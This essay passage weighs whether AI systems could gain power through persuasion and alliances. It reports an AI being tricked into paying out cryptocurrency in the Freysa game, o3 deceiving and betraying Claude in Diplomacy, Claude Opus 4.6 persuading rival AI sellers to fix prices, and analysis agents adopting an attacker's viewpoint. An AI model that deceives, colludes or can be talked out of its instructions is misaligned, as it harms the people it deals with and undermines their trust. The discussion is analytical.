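Later that year, the makers of Freysa, an online game, put an AI in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency, told it never to give the money away, and charged players a fee to try to change its mind. The AI turned down 481 messages. The player who sent the 482nd convinced it that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and it paid out about $47,000. An AI that holds money independently would have to keep resisting such tricks for as long as it had anything worth stealing.

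### Bargaining with rivals

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe. Its seven players negotiate in private and are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, built to choose good moves and write messages that fitted them, played 40 games online against people and scored more than twice their average. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games and concluded that Cicero won through strategy. It was less good at deception and persuasion, which suggests that its victories depended more on the kind of skill a chess program has than on the political skills that brought Stalin to power.

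Newer language models seem more devious, though so far the evidence comes mostly from games against other AI systems. The media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against each other in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others. In one game it drew Claude Opus 4 into an alliance by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed it. In early 2026 Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a simulated vending business, and the model persuaded rival AI sellers to fix prices.

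People had told these systems to win. As in chess, the players in Diplomacy start on roughly equal terms, and what they did in one game usually doesn't carry over to the next. Cortés's allies, by contrast, could have abandoned or killed him. No AI has yet shown that it can hold together an alliance of people who know it is an AI, have other options and remember its earlier betrayals.

### Where success is easy to check

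Current models are strongest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately and developers can train a system on millions of attempts. Short conversations are harder to score, though asking people their views before and after worked in the 2025 persuasion study. A shop's profits take weeks to appear, and it may take years to find out whether an ally is loyal. If training works best with quick and reliable feedback, AI systems should become skilled at hacking and persuasion before they become good at keeping a coalition together.

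The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of this unevenness. The investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They also noticed that the agents tended to adopt the point of view of the attacker they were reading about.

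AI systems have made some progress even where feedback is slow. Within about six months, Claudius went from losing money to making a profit in most weeks, although customers could still talk it into bad deals.
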